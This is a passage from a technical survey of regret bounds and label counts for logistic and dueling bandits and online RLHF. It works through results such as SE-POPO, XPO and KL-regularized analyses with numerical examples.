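At a range of 5, the permanent term in the 2021 bound is 258. On the worst menu, the transitory term is 15,000, and the permanent term would exceed it only after kappa³ × d² rounds, which is 340 million. If the transitory term is only d² = 100, the permanent term is already larger, but it is still smaller than a transitory term of d³ = 1,000.

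At a range of 10, the permanent term drops to 21, so the transitory term dominates even on the best menu. On the worst menu, the permanent term overtakes it only after about 10^15 rounds. The sqrt(T/kappa*) rate therefore applies to a phase that a learner with a wide reward range may never reach.

The bound is much larger with its constants included, which Faury and colleagues state in full. With S = 5 and 95% confidence, the leading term is 3.5 million, compared with 3,162 without them, and the term with kappa is about 530 million, compared with 15,000. The bound first falls below the trivial limit of T after roughly 40 billion rounds, so it provides no guarantee for a run of 100,000 labels.

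These algorithms are also hard to run. Faury and colleagues' second algorithm solves a non-convex optimisation problem in every round and adds a new constraint after each outcome. Abeille and colleagues offer a convex version with the same guarantees up to constants, but it solves one convex problem per action. This is feasible for ten candidate responses, but not for every text a language model could write.

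### What the lower bound rules out

Abeille and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat the rate d × sqrt(T/kappa*) when the actions form the unit sphere and T is at least d² × kappa*. Their argument starts from an algorithm that does well on some theta:

1. On the sphere, the best action points in the same direction as theta. Low regret means playing close to that direction nearly all the time.
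2. The algorithm therefore learns little about the d − 1 directions at right angles to it.
3. Change theta slightly in those directions. If the squared distance is of order sqrt(kappa*/T), the outcomes look almost the same, so the algorithm behaves as before.
4. The best action has now moved. Each round costs about (squared distance)/kappa*, which adds up to order sqrt(T/kappa*) over T rounds. The number of neglected directions supplies the factor of d.

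The lower bound is local, meaning that for every theta there is a nearby alternative such that no algorithm can have small regret on both. This is stronger than the usual lower bound, which only shows that some hard problem exists.

The bounds establish how regret scales, but not how large it is. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same construction with explicit constants. Its lower bound for logistic rewards is d × sqrt(T/kappa*) divided by 4096 × S × (1 + 2S). With 10 features, 100,000 rounds and S = 5, this guarantees a worst-case regret of at least 0.001 of a thumbs-up. The theory does not determine where the actual worst case lies between that figure and the trivial limit of 100,000. With S = 10, the lower bound does not yet apply, because d² × kappa* is 2.2 million, which is more than the number of rounds.

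### Rewards beyond the linear model

To cover nonlinear reward models, such as neural networks, theorists often replace d with the eluder dimension, which measures how many times a learner can fit its past data well and still mispredict the next point. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, show that this can bring back the exponential factor that Faury and colleagues removed. The eluder dimension of the whole class of logistic models grows exponentially with S when d is large enough, whereas for linear models it is roughly d.

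They fix this by counting surprises only among reward functions close to the true one. The slope hardly varies within this neighbourhood, so the dimension falls back to about d times a logarithm. The exponential factor moves to a lower-order term, which covers the rounds the learner takes to reach the neighbourhood.

The exponential growth is very slow. In the lower bound for logistic models, the exponential factor is exp(b/4300), where b is the smaller of ⌊S⌋ and d − 1. For S = 10, this factor is at most about 1.002. The result therefore shows a flaw in a proof technique, but not that the technique does harm at realistic reward ranges.

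The bound from Bakhtiari and colleagues requires the average outcome of each action to follow the logistic curve, but they stress that a logistic model need not have generated the observations. This weakens the assumption for scores between 0 and 1, which can vary around their average in any way. It makes no difference for binary labels, because the average of a 0/1 outcome determines its whole distribution. Errors from inattention move the averages off the curve, so this bound fails along with the others.

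### A smaller price for features when the menu is short

The factor of d in d × sqrt(T) comes from allowing infinitely many actions on the menu. If the learner chooses among K actions in each round, regret of order sqrt(d × T) is possible, which is 100 times lower for 10,000 features. Earlier algorithms that achieved this for logistic bandits needed the features on the menus to vary in every direction, and began with a phase of random choices. In the most favourable case, their bounds include a term of d^5, which is 100,000 for 10 features.

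Bae and Lee (2026), in *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions*, remove both requirements. This matters for language models, whose features may occupy a small part of the available space. Their algorithm, SupSplitLog, works through a series of precision levels in each round, with an allowed error of 1/2 at the first level, 1/4 at the second, and so on:

1. If the estimate for some action is less precise than the current level demands, the learner plays the least certain action and files the outcome under that level.
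2. If every estimate is already precise to within 1/sqrt(T), it plays the action with the highest estimate.
3. Otherwise, it discards the actions that are clearly worse than the leader and moves on to the next level.

Within a level, the learner uses the features to choose actions, without using that level's outcomes. Those outcomes are therefore independent, so the proof can bound the error of each action separately instead of the error of all d weights at once. This makes the regret bound smaller by a factor of sqrt(d).

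A logistic curve adds a complication because the weight of each outcome depends on a slope that the learner has to estimate from outcomes. SupSplitLog deals with this by splitting each level's data in two. It uses one part to make a rough estimate of theta, and hence of the slopes, and the other to correct that estimate once.

The full bound is kappa × sqrt(d × T) + kappa^2.5 × d^2.5, so the leading term again depends on kappa. In the worked example with a range of 5, the first term alone is 150,000, and the second is 88 million. The leading term improves on Faury and colleagues' d × sqrt(T) only if d exceeds kappa², which is about 26 features at a range of 1 but more than 22,000 at a range of 5. In Bae and Lee's simulations, the algorithm did best when the features were concentrated in few dimensions, while an older method was competitive when they spread across the whole space.

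### When the model writes its own menu

SupSplitLog also assumes that the menus are independent of the learner's past actions and their outcomes. A language model trained online violates this assumption, because once the developer has updated it on a batch of labels, the candidates it writes for the next prompt depend on those labels. Outcomes assigned to the same level are then no longer independent given the menus, so the argument that removes a factor of sqrt(d) from the regret bound fails.

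A developer could restore independence by drawing all candidates from the unchanged reference policy, but this gives up the better coverage that online learning is meant to provide.

*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (Jin, 2026) shows that a better proof cannot fully remove the problem. If menus may depend on history, the best possible regret for K actions is of order K^(1/4) × sqrt(d × T) when K ≤ d and T ≥ d². In the hard case, an adversary builds each menu from directions in which the learner's estimate is still poor and hides one good action among others that look the same. The adversary switches to other directions by the time the learner finds the good action.

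The penalty is a factor of 1.4 with four candidates per prompt, and 10 with 10,000 features and 10,000 candidates. Dependence on history therefore need not carry a large penalty in RLHF, where there are few candidates per prompt. But Jin studies linear rewards with Gaussian noise, and the proof does not yield an equivalent result for logistic rewards. The matching algorithm also takes far too long to run.

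The adversary in the lower bound may also know theta, so it can choose menus that are much worse for the learner than a language model's. Still, training a model against an estimated reward skews its menus towards text whose reward is overestimated.

Faury and colleagues' bound allows the set of available actions to depend on history, because the proof requires only that the learner choose each action before seeing the outcome. Abeille and colleagues define kappa* for one fixed set of actions, so their faster rate does not apply directly to prompts that change every round.

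Even where a regret bound applies, it compares the learner with the best available action. If the model writes four poor responses and the learner picks the best of them, regret in that round is zero. Low regret therefore shows that the learner selects well among the model's responses, but not that those responses are good.

### Judging only the final choice

Developers often collect labels from paid annotators before release, when bad responses do little harm and the final policy is what matters. Simple regret suits this setting because it measures how far the action the learner recommends after T rounds of exploration falls short of the best action.

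Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Recommend*, prove that the best possible worst-case rate for simple regret is d/sqrt(kappa* × T). Averaging the 2021 regret bound over T rounds gives the same rate, but only in expectation and for an action picked at random from the run. Their algorithm, MULOG, has a high-probability guarantee for the action it recommends. In each round it plays the action whose success probability is most uncertain, taking the local slope into account, regardless of how good the action is.

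Freedom to experiment does not improve the rate in the hard case, because every action lies on the same flat stretch of the curve and none is more informative than the rest. Outside that case, it can help a great deal. Liu and colleagues simulated a problem with 8 features and 128 actions, all with log-odds between 3 and 5. MULOG needed several thousand rounds to get within 0.01 of the best success probability. When they added 14 actions with log-odds near 0, where each outcome carries about 14 times as much information as at log-odds of 4, MULOG used a large share of its rounds on them and, in most runs, reached the same accuracy within a few hundred rounds. Algorithms designed for low cumulative regret avoid such actions, because playing them adds a lot of regret.

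Solving d/sqrt(kappa* × T) = epsilon for T gives d²/(kappa* × epsilon²) labels, which falls as the reward range widens. This count applies only when epsilon is an error in probability, such as the probability of a thumbs-up. RLHF usually measures reward in log-odds, and near the best action, an error of 0.1 in log-odds is an error of only 0.1/kappa* in probability. Substituting that for epsilon gives d² × kappa*/0.1² labels, which grows exponentially with the reward range. For 10 features, this is 1.5 million labels when the best action has log-odds of 5, and 220 million when it has log-odds of 10. The d²/epsilon² rule, which omits kappa, gives 10,000.

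MULOG's guarantee also has a second term, an unspecified polynomial in d and kappa divided by T^(3/4) × sqrt(kappa*), which shrinks only slightly faster than the leading term. Even if the polynomial were as small as kappa × d, the leading term would dominate only after T exceeded kappa^4, about 500 million rounds at a range of 5.

The proof covers a single fixed set of actions, but a language model has to respond well to every prompt. Liu and colleagues expect their methods to extend to changing contexts, such as prompts, but leave that to future work.

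## What changes when the learner compares two responses instead of scoring one?

Unlike a thumbs-up, a preference label depends on two responses. If the reward is linear, a comparison is still one round of a logistic bandit, and the action is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The same methods for estimating theta therefore apply.

Suppose a response has two features, accuracy and length, with reward weights 2 and −1. Response A has features (0.9, 0.6) and a reward of 1.2. Response B has features (0.5, 0.2) and a reward of 0.8. The difference vector is (0.4, 0.4) and its weighted sum is 0.4, so A wins 60% of the time.

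Working with differences has some side effects:

- Anything the two responses have in common cancels out, so labels carry no information about it.
- A response compared with itself gives a vector of zeros and a coin flip, so a learner gains nothing by showing its favourite response twice.
- If rewards run from −5 to 5, reward gaps run from −10 to 10, and kappa rises from 150 to 22,000.

### Regret for a pair

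When the learner shows two responses per round, each can fall short of the best available reward, and papers combine the two shortfalls in different ways. For example, if the best available response has a reward of 3 and the learner shows responses with rewards of 3 and 1, the shortfalls are 0 and 2.

- Average regret is the mean of the two shortfalls, which is 1.
- Weak regret counts only the better response, so it is 0.
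- Strong regret counts only the worse response, so it is 2.

Strong regret is always between one and two times average regret, so a bound on either gives a bound on the other. Weak regret can be far smaller. It is zero if the learner always shows the best response next to an experimental one, however bad the experimental response is. Weak regret suits an interface where people keep the better response and lose nothing by seeing the other.

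Li and colleagues use average regret for deployment, which averages the shortfalls of the two responses. They note that some earlier work counts only one of the responses, so the learner can explore with the other without adding to its regret. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) adds the two shortfalls, so its regret is twice the average regret for the same behaviour.

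### Choosing two good responses that are worth comparing

To keep average regret low, the learner needs two responses that are both good, but different enough for the label to be informative. Li and colleagues adapt a selection rule that Aadirupa Saha proposed in 2021:

1. Estimate theta, along with a confidence set of plausible weights.
2. Keep the promising responses. A response is promising if, against each rival, some plausible weights rate it at least as highly.
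3. Among the promising responses, show the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain.
4. Update the estimate with the label.

As long as the confidence set contains the true theta, the best response is promising. The learner shows the two promising responses whose gap is most uncertain, so the gap between the best response and either of them is no more uncertain than the gap between the two. A promising response can trail the best one by at most twice the uncertainty in their gap. Each response shown therefore trails the best one by at most twice the uncertainty in the gap between the two shown, and the label then reduces that uncertainty.

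Li and colleagues add up these uncertainties over T rounds and get a regret bound of order d × sqrt(kappa × T). They credit the earlier bound, d × kappa × sqrt(T), to Saha. Di and colleagues obtain d × B^1.5 × sqrt(T), where B is the largest possible length of theta. They assume feature vectors of length at most 1, so R_max is 2B. The table uses 10 features and 100,000 rounds, and sets constants and logarithms to 1.

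| Bound | R_max = 5 | R_max = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Saha | 480,000 | 70 million |
| Li and colleagues | 39,000 | 470,000 |
| Di and colleagues | 12,500 | 35,000 |
| Largest possible average regret | 500,000 | 1 million |

The leading term of Di and colleagues' bound does not depend on kappa, but terms that matter less as T grows may still depend on it, so the bound could be much weaker early in a run.

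A small set of actions can again reduce the dependence on d. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020), an early preprint that Saha co-wrote, reports regret of order sqrt(d × T) and a matching lower bound. Di and colleagues also call their rate nearly optimal, although it is larger by a factor of sqrt(d). As in logistic bandits, the extra factor probably comes from allowing very large sets of actions.

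Other work relaxes the assumptions about the reward and the curve. Bengs and colleagues (2022) allow any suitable increasing curve to convert the reward gap into a win probability. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) replaces the linear reward with an unknown nonlinear one. It still requires stochastic transitivity, meaning that preferences follow a consistent ranking, so it doesn't cover cyclic preferences.

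### The best response against itself

For logistic bandits, Abeille and colleagues' bound of d × sqrt(T/kappa*) improves as the logistic curve gets flatter around the best action. Pairwise comparisons lose this benefit. When two responses are both close to the best, the gap between their rewards is near 0, however high the rewards are. The logistic curve has its maximum slope of 1/4 at a gap of 0, so kappa*, the inverse of that slope, is always 4.

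In the earlier example with 10 features, 100,000 rounds and a best action with log-odds of 5, the long-run term was 258 lost thumbs-ups. With kappa* = 4, the same formula gives 1,581, but this loss is measured in win probability against the best response.

Comparisons do better, however, when loss is measured in reward, because losses near the best action are then kappa* times as large. The 258 lost thumbs-ups from scoring single responses correspond to a reward loss of about 39,000, while the 1,581 from comparisons correspond to about 6,300. A user who gives a thumbs-up to 99.3% of good responses provides little information about which of them is better. Comparing two of them provides as much information about a small gap in reward as one bit of feedback can.

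This also explains why kappa can disappear from the leading term of Di and colleagues' bound. A learner that compares promising responses moves towards the steep part of the curve as it improves, and only its early comparisons have to be on the flat part.

### Learning from each label once

The standard way to estimate theta is to refit it to all the labels collected so far each time a new one arrives. After 100,000 labels, each refit has to process all 100,000, usually several times. Even at one pass per refit, the whole run would process about five billion labels, counting repeats.

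Li and colleagues replace the refit with an update that uses each label once and then discards it. It relies on an observation from work on logistic bandits, that a quadratic function approximates the total loss on past labels well. A quadratic needs only a centre and a matrix of curvatures, so the learner stores the current weights and a d × d matrix of accumulated information. For each new label, it does the following:

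1. It computes the win probability that the current weights predict, and subtracts this from the label to get the error.
2. It adds the new comparison's estimated information to the matrix.
3. It moves the weights along the difference vector in proportion to the error, with smaller steps in directions where it already has a lot of information.
4. If the weights have become longer than the assumed maximum, it moves them back within the limit.
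5. It recomputes the new comparison's information at the updated weights and stores that version.

If there is only one weight and we ignore a constant step size, an error of 0.4 moves the weight by about 0.04 when the accumulated information is 10. Once the accumulated information reaches 100, the same error moves it by 0.004.

The computation needed for each update no longer grows with the number of labels, but it does grow with the number of features. The experiments used 4,096 features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, so the full matrix would have 17 million entries. Li and colleagues therefore approximated the matrix calculations without storing the full matrix.

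In a test with 6,400 randomly chosen comparisons, the one-pass method took 1,456 seconds and reached 69.0% accuracy on unseen pairs. Maximum likelihood took 4,876 seconds and reached 69.5%, a difference in accuracy no larger than the variation between runs. The one-pass method therefore saves a lot of computation, but this test provides no evidence that it saves labels. In another experiment, it reached higher accuracy than ordinary gradient descent from fewer than 10,000 labels, but gradient descent may not have used all the information in the labels.

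### Turning comparisons into rewards

Another approach, used in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), is to keep the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged and convert comparisons into the numerical rewards it expects. When the algorithm needs the reward of a response, an intermediate program checks whether earlier labels determine it closely enough. If they don't, annotators compare the response with a fixed baseline several times, and the program converts the response's win rate into log-odds. A response that beats the baseline 73% of the time gets a reward about 1 higher than the baseline's.

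Any algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards can then learn from preferences, and its existing guarantees carry over. For preferences that no reward function can describe, Wang and colleagues reduce the problem to a game between two players, each trying to produce the preferred response.

The conversion can require many labels, though. Measuring a gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 labels if the response is as good as the baseline, 15,000 if it is better by 5, and 2.2 million if it is better by 10. Preference learning is therefore about as easy as ordinary reinforcement learning only while the baseline remains close in quality to the responses it is compared with.

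Pacchiano, Saha and Lee extended the theory to whole trajectories in *Dueling RL* (2021). A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a conversation with several turns. The annotator compares two trajectories and gives one bit of feedback for the pair, so the learner isn't told which step made the difference. The learner also can't choose a trajectory directly, because the environment, or the user in a conversation, determines part of it. It has to choose policies whose typical trajectories are informative to compare, while also learning how the environment responds. This second difficulty disappears for a single response to a prompt, because the model writes every token.

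### Where exp(R_max) comes from

The rising cost of comparisons with a baseline is an instance of a general problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to a step that earlier proofs for online RLHF share. Labels bound the error in predicted win probabilities, but regret depends on the error in rewards. For small errors,

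error in reward gap ≈ error in win probability / slope of the logistic curve at that gap

When the rewards of two responses differ by R_max, the slope of the win probability as a function of the reward gap is about exp(−R_max), so the error in reward can be exp(R_max) times the error in win probability. Regret is multiplied by the same factor, and the number of labels needed is multiplied by its square, exp(2 × R_max).

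How often this problem arises depends on which responses the learner compares. Some online methods draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. This works well at first, when the two policies are similar. Suppose training has since produced a response whose reward exceeds the reference response's by some margin, and a new candidate's reward is higher by another 1. To test whether the candidate is an improvement, the learner can compare both responses with the reference response or compare them with each other. The table shows how many labels each method needs at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

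| Lead of the current response over the reference | Win rates of the current response and the candidate against the reference | Labels needed using the reference | Labels needed using a direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 73.1% | 140 | 34 |
| 2 | 88.1% and 95.3% | 460 | 34 |
| 5 | 99.3% and 99.8% | 8,000 | 34 |
| 10 | 99.995% and 99.998% | 1.2 million | 34 |

Chen and colleagues observed a similar effect in a language model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with iterative direct preference optimisation, using another model to label the responses. In one run, both responses came from the current policy, while in the other, one came from the initial policy. After the third round, the win rates against the initial model were close, at 91.2% and 89.4%, but the average rewards were much further apart.

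The printed table shows a higher average reward for the run that used the initial policy, which contradicts the paper's text. The table probably swaps the two third-round values, because the paper's main results list an average of −0.02 for ordinary iterative training. If so, the average rose from −3.35 to −0.02 between rounds two and three when both responses came from the current policy, and from −4.09 to −2.63 when one came from the initial policy.

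### XPO and an open question

Drawing both responses from the current policy avoids comparisons against weak responses, but it leaves exploration to chance. Annotators can't judge a kind of response that the policy never generates. In 2024, Xie and colleagues introduced Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which explores deliberately by adding optimism to direct preference optimisation.

As Chen and colleagues describe this family of methods, the learner looks for a reward function with a high sum of the likelihood of the labels and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the best value of the KL-penalised objective that any policy could reach if that reward function were true. Among reward functions that fit the labels equally well, the learner therefore prefers the one with the largest bonus.

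In practice, the learner doesn't need to search over reward functions, because the formula for the best policy links rewards to probabilities. Substituting it into the bonus, and measuring value relative to the reference policy's average reward, gives

bonus = −(1/eta) × average of log(policy probability / reference probability)

where the average is over responses that the reference policy writes. The bonus therefore rewards the policy for making those responses less likely. Since probabilities must add up to 1, other responses become more likely and annotators get to judge them.

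XPO is simple to implement, and its guarantee covers nonlinear rewards. However, the number of labels in the guarantee grows exponentially with the reward range. Xie and colleagues asked whether any sample-efficient online algorithm avoids this growth. According to Chen and colleagues, Xie's group conjectured that it might be unavoidable.

There is reason to expect that it is avoidable, because a learner can always compare two responses directly, and choosing the better one doesn't require measuring a large gap. The difficulty is finding good responses to compare when the learner starts from a poor policy and can't test every pair.

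### How SE-POPO removes the exponential factor

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the reward-based bonus with one based on win probability. It draws the opponent from a separate policy, called the sampler, which starts as the reference policy and is upgraded in stages.

1. For each prompt, the current policy writes one response and the sampler writes the other.
2. An annotator picks the better response.
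3. The learner updates the policy to fit all labels in the current stage, with a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the sampler.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the learner picks one of that stage's policies at random and makes it the new sampler.
5. It repeats the process for about R_max stages and returns a randomly chosen policy from the last one.

Within a stage, the algorithm is designed to keep preference regret low. Preference regret is how much less often the algorithm's responses beat the sampler's than the best response would. It has no exponential factor because the labels measure win rates directly. It grows as sqrt(d × n) over n rounds, plus a term for the KL penalty.

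What remains is to convert a small preference regret into a small shortfall in reward. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward is at most 1 higher than the sampler's, then

shortfall in reward ≤ 20 × R_max × shortfall in win probability

where both shortfalls are relative to the best response. The proof distinguishes two main cases. A response that leads the sampler by at most 1 beats it less than 75% of the time. If the best response beats the sampler more than 80% of the time, the shortfall in win probability is at least 0.05. The shortfall in reward can't exceed R_max, which is 20 × R_max × 0.05, so the inequality holds. Otherwise the best response can't be far ahead of the sampler either. The relevant gaps are then small, apart from one easy exception, and the curve is steep enough for the two shortfalls to be roughly proportional.

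An example shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose the sampler's reward is 0 and the best response's reward is 10. A response with a reward of 1 falls short of the best by 9 in reward and 0.27 in win probability against the sampler. The inequality allows a reward shortfall of up to 54, so it holds. A response with a reward of 5 falls short by 5 in reward but only 0.0066 in win probability, because it already beats the sampler 99.3% of the time. The inequality now allows a reward shortfall of only 1.3, so it fails.

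The stages deal with this problem. When the sampler is far below the best response, the best response would beat it almost every time. A policy with low preference regret must beat the sampler nearly as often, so it has to be better than the sampler by a constant amount. In the proof, each stage brings the sampler about 1 closer to the best response, and after about R_max stages it is usually within 1.

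### The seventh power of R_max

The theorem states that SE-POPO finds a policy within epsilon of the best after a number of labels of order

d × R_max^7 × log(N/delta) / epsilon²

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and delta is the probability of failure. The seventh power builds up as follows:

- Converting win probability into reward multiplies the error by R_max.
- The chance that a stage fails to improve the sampler is proportional to this error, and adding it up over R_max stages gives R_max².
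- If the final sampler is not good enough, the shortfall can be as large as R_max, which gives R_max³.
- Squaring the error to get the number of labels per stage gives R_max^6.
- Multiplying by the number of stages gives R_max^7.

| R_max | Polynomial factor, R_max^7 | Exponential factor, exp(2 × R_max) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 55 |
| 5 | 78,000 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 490 million |

If we ignore constants, the polynomial factor is smaller only when R_max exceeds about 6.6, a gap at which the better response wins 99.9% of the time. Prompts with one correct answer may well have gaps this large. But even at an R_max of 10, with d = 10 and epsilon = 0.1, the formula gives 10 billion labels, so it answers the theoretical question but isn't useful for setting a budget.

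The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that win probabilities, not just rewards, are linear in d features of the prompt and both responses. A linear reward doesn't satisfy this under the Bradley-Terry model, because the logistic function is nonlinear, so d is not the number of features in the reward. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other models by replacing d with a more general measure of complexity, but they don't calculate how that measure grows with R_max. The general version of the theorem could therefore contain a hidden factor that is exponential in R_max, like the one in the eluder dimension of logistic models.

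The theorem also requires an extremely weak KL penalty. 1/eta must shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds per stage. With a million rounds per stage, 1/eta would have to be below about 0.001, but the experiments used 0.1.

### What the SE-POPO experiments tested

Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no exploration bonus. All three started from the same Llama 3 model and trained for three rounds on the same prompts, with a reward model in place of human annotators. The comparison used the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, in which a stronger language model judges responses, with a correction for length.

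| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average response length on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4% | 36.1% | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% | 2,358 |

SE-POPO has the best scores, but its lead over XPO on held-out prompts is only 0.3 points, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs. The lead is larger on AlpacaEval, but Chen and colleagues used that benchmark to choose the strength of the exploration bonus for both methods, so it is a poor independent test.

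The experiments also leave out the mechanism that removes the exponential factor, which is a separate sampler upgraded at intervals. For all three methods, the code instead draws both responses from the latest policy in each round. The results therefore compare bonuses but do not test whether staged samplers reduce the number of labels needed when reward gaps are large.

Chen and colleagues also simplified the bonus. The full version requires new responses from the policy during each update, which was too slow, so they kept only the part that lowers the probability of responses the sampler has already written. They prove that this makes little difference when the KL penalty is weak. The simplified bonus resembles XPO's, except that it passes through the logistic curve, so the incentive fades once a response has become very unlikely. Both bonuses encourage longer responses, which may explain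 some of the difference from DPO in the table.

### A slower rate that is polynomial in every parameter

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that existing ways of choosing pairs can fail for exponentially long periods. One of its examples covers XPO, which compares the learner's response with one from the reference policy. The three possible responses have rewards of 0, 10 and 8, and the reference policy almost always gives the one with a reward of 0. The learner's response wins every comparison, whether its reward is 10 or 8, so an optimistic learner assigns both good responses the maximum reward and picks each half the time. With probability at least 1/64, this continues for up to 11,000 rounds if the reference policy is concentrated enough on the bad response.

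Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail if the learner's optimism is relative to a fixed policy. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0, but the learner knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 2, and eta is 5. If the first comparison is between the two bad responses, the learner still doesn't know how they compare with the good one. When the fixed policy favours the good response, optimism leads the learner to assume that the bad ones are better by the full range of 2. It then gives the good response a probability of at most exp(−10), so it keeps comparing the bad ones with each other instead of requesting the easily obtained label that would correct its mistake. With probability at least 16%, its shortfall stays above 0.5 for about 11,000 rounds, even though all the true gaps are small.

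Li and Yan address this problem by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They also measure optimism relative to the current policy. The learner therefore explores responses whose advantage over its recent behaviour is uncertain, and the comparison helps resolve that uncertainty. As in SE-POPO, the opponent improves with the learner, but it does so every round instead of in stages.

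Li and Yan's regret bound grows as T^((beta+1)/(beta+2)), where beta = 1/eta is the strength of the KL penalty, and its other factors are polynomial in the number of responses and the reward range. The bound requires that the reference policy doesn't strongly favour responses that people dislike. Without a KL penalty, beta is 0 and the exponent is 1/2, as in the usual bounds. The exponent rises to 0.505 at a beta of 0.02, a value they cite for InstructGPT, and to 2/3 at a beta of 1. Halving the error multiplies the number of labels needed by 2^(2+beta). That factor is 4 without a penalty, about 4.1 when beta is 0.02 and 8 when beta is 1, so a weak penalty slows learning only slightly.

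A much bigger limitation is how the regret grows with the number of responses. The proof covers a learner that chooses from a fixed list of A responses, without prompts, and learns about each one separately. For beta = 0, the regret is of order (A^1.5 × R_max^1.5 + A² × R_max) × sqrt(T). With ten responses, an R_max of 5 and an error of 0.1, this gives 73 million labels, again ignoring constants. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10^47 different ten-token responses, so a useful result would need features that let the learner generalise from one response to another.

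### Is any dependence on R_max unavoidable?

Li and Yan's two lower bounds apply only to particular ways of choosing pairs, so other algorithms can avoid these failures. The bounds are also small. For the example with rewards of 0, 10 and 8, the proof guarantees only a shortfall of 0.01 per round with probability 1/64, or an expected regret of about 2 over 11,000 rounds. The actual loss would be larger, because a learner that splits its choices between rewards of 10 and 8 loses 1 per round in plain reward.

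None of these papers proves an exponential lower bound for every online algorithm, and SE-POPO's theorem rules one out under its own assumptions. Di and colleagues bound regret measured in reward, and averaging their bound over a long run gives a policy whose shortfall has no kappa in the leading term. This suggests that a learner that chooses its own comparisons can avoid the factor of sqrt(kappa) that Li and colleagues, in an early version of their paper, said they believed was necessary when the final shortfall is measured in reward.

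Nobody has shown that the seventh power is necessary either, and it comes from a proof that combines several worst cases. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factor forces a slower rate in T when there is a KL penalty. SE-POPO doesn't contradict this, because its usual rate of 1/epsilon² requires the penalty to vanish as the number of rounds grows.

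## Does a penalty for moving away from the starting model reduce the labels needed?

Most of the label counts so far grow as 1/epsilon², so halving the error takes four times as many labels. With a KL penalty, the count can grow as 1/epsilon, so halving the error takes only twice as many labels. This faster rate applies when epsilon is the error in the KL-penalised objective, not in plain reward.

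### Why small reward errors cost so little

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives two responses equally often, the reward gap is 1, and eta = 1. The best policy picks the better response 73.1% of the time. A learner that overestimates the gap by 0.2 picks it 76.9% of the time, and its shortfall in the penalised objective is 0.0037. Halving the overestimate to 0.1 reduces the shortfall to 0.00095, about a quarter as large.

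With the penalty, a small deviation from the best policy lowers the objective in proportion to the square of the deviation. Without a penalty, the best policy always picks the response with the highest reward, and a small error can reverse that choice. If two rewards differ by 0.2 and the learner's estimate of the gap is wrong by slightly more than that, it can pick the worse response and lose 0.2 every time. Halving the error only halves the largest loss of this kind.

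Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove the general result. If a learner uses the policy that is optimal for its estimated reward, then

shortfall ≤ eta × average squared error of the estimated reward

The average is over the responses of a policy that lies between the learner's and the best one. The argument goes like this:

1. The optimal policy for any reward has an exact formula, so the shortfall depends only on the true and the estimated rewards.
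2. Start with the estimate equal to the true reward. The shortfall is zero, and so is its slope, because the policy is at the maximum.
3. Move the estimate gradually towards the learner's actual estimate. The shortfall rises at a rate equal to eta, times the fraction of the way covered so far, times the variance of the error across responses.
4. Add up these increases. For small errors the total is about (eta/2) × the variance, which is less than eta times the average squared error.

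Only the variance matters because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy.

With n labels, the squared error of a reward estimate shrinks as 1/n. The shortfall therefore shrinks as eta/n, so about eta/epsilon labels are enough to reduce it to epsilon. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that earlier proofs for the penalised objective gave 1/epsilon² because they reused the analysis of bandits without a penalty. Those proofs bound the reward errors under the learner's policy and the best policy separately, even though these errors nearly cancel when the two policies are close.

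### When the faster rate begins

The 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues also gives a lower bound for both preference labels and numerical rewards. On the hardest problems, any algorithm needs a number of labels at least of order min(eta/epsilon, 1/epsilon²) times the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The faster eta/epsilon rate can therefore apply only when epsilon is below 1/eta.

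Standard implementations set 1/eta between 0.01 and 0.1, so eta is between 10 and 100, according to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026). The table omits constants and logarithms. The theorem covers only errors below 1/256, so the first two rows apply its formula outside that range.

| Error (epsilon) | eta = 10 | eta = 100 | No penalty |
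|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

At an error of 0.1, which most of the earlier examples used, a penalty of ordinary strength doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. The policy's odds of choosing one response over another grow exponentially with eta times the gap between their rewards. At eta = 100, an error of 0.1 in that gap changes the odds by a factor of 22,000, so the policy switches from one response to the other almost as abruptly as it would without a penalty.

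Zhao and colleagues match the faster rate with a procedure that collects labels in two stages:

1. The reference policy writes pairs of responses, annotators label them, and the learner fits a reward function.
2. The policy that is optimal for this reward function writes new pairs, and annotators label those too.
3. The learner fits the reward again to both sets of labels and outputs the policy that is optimal for the result.

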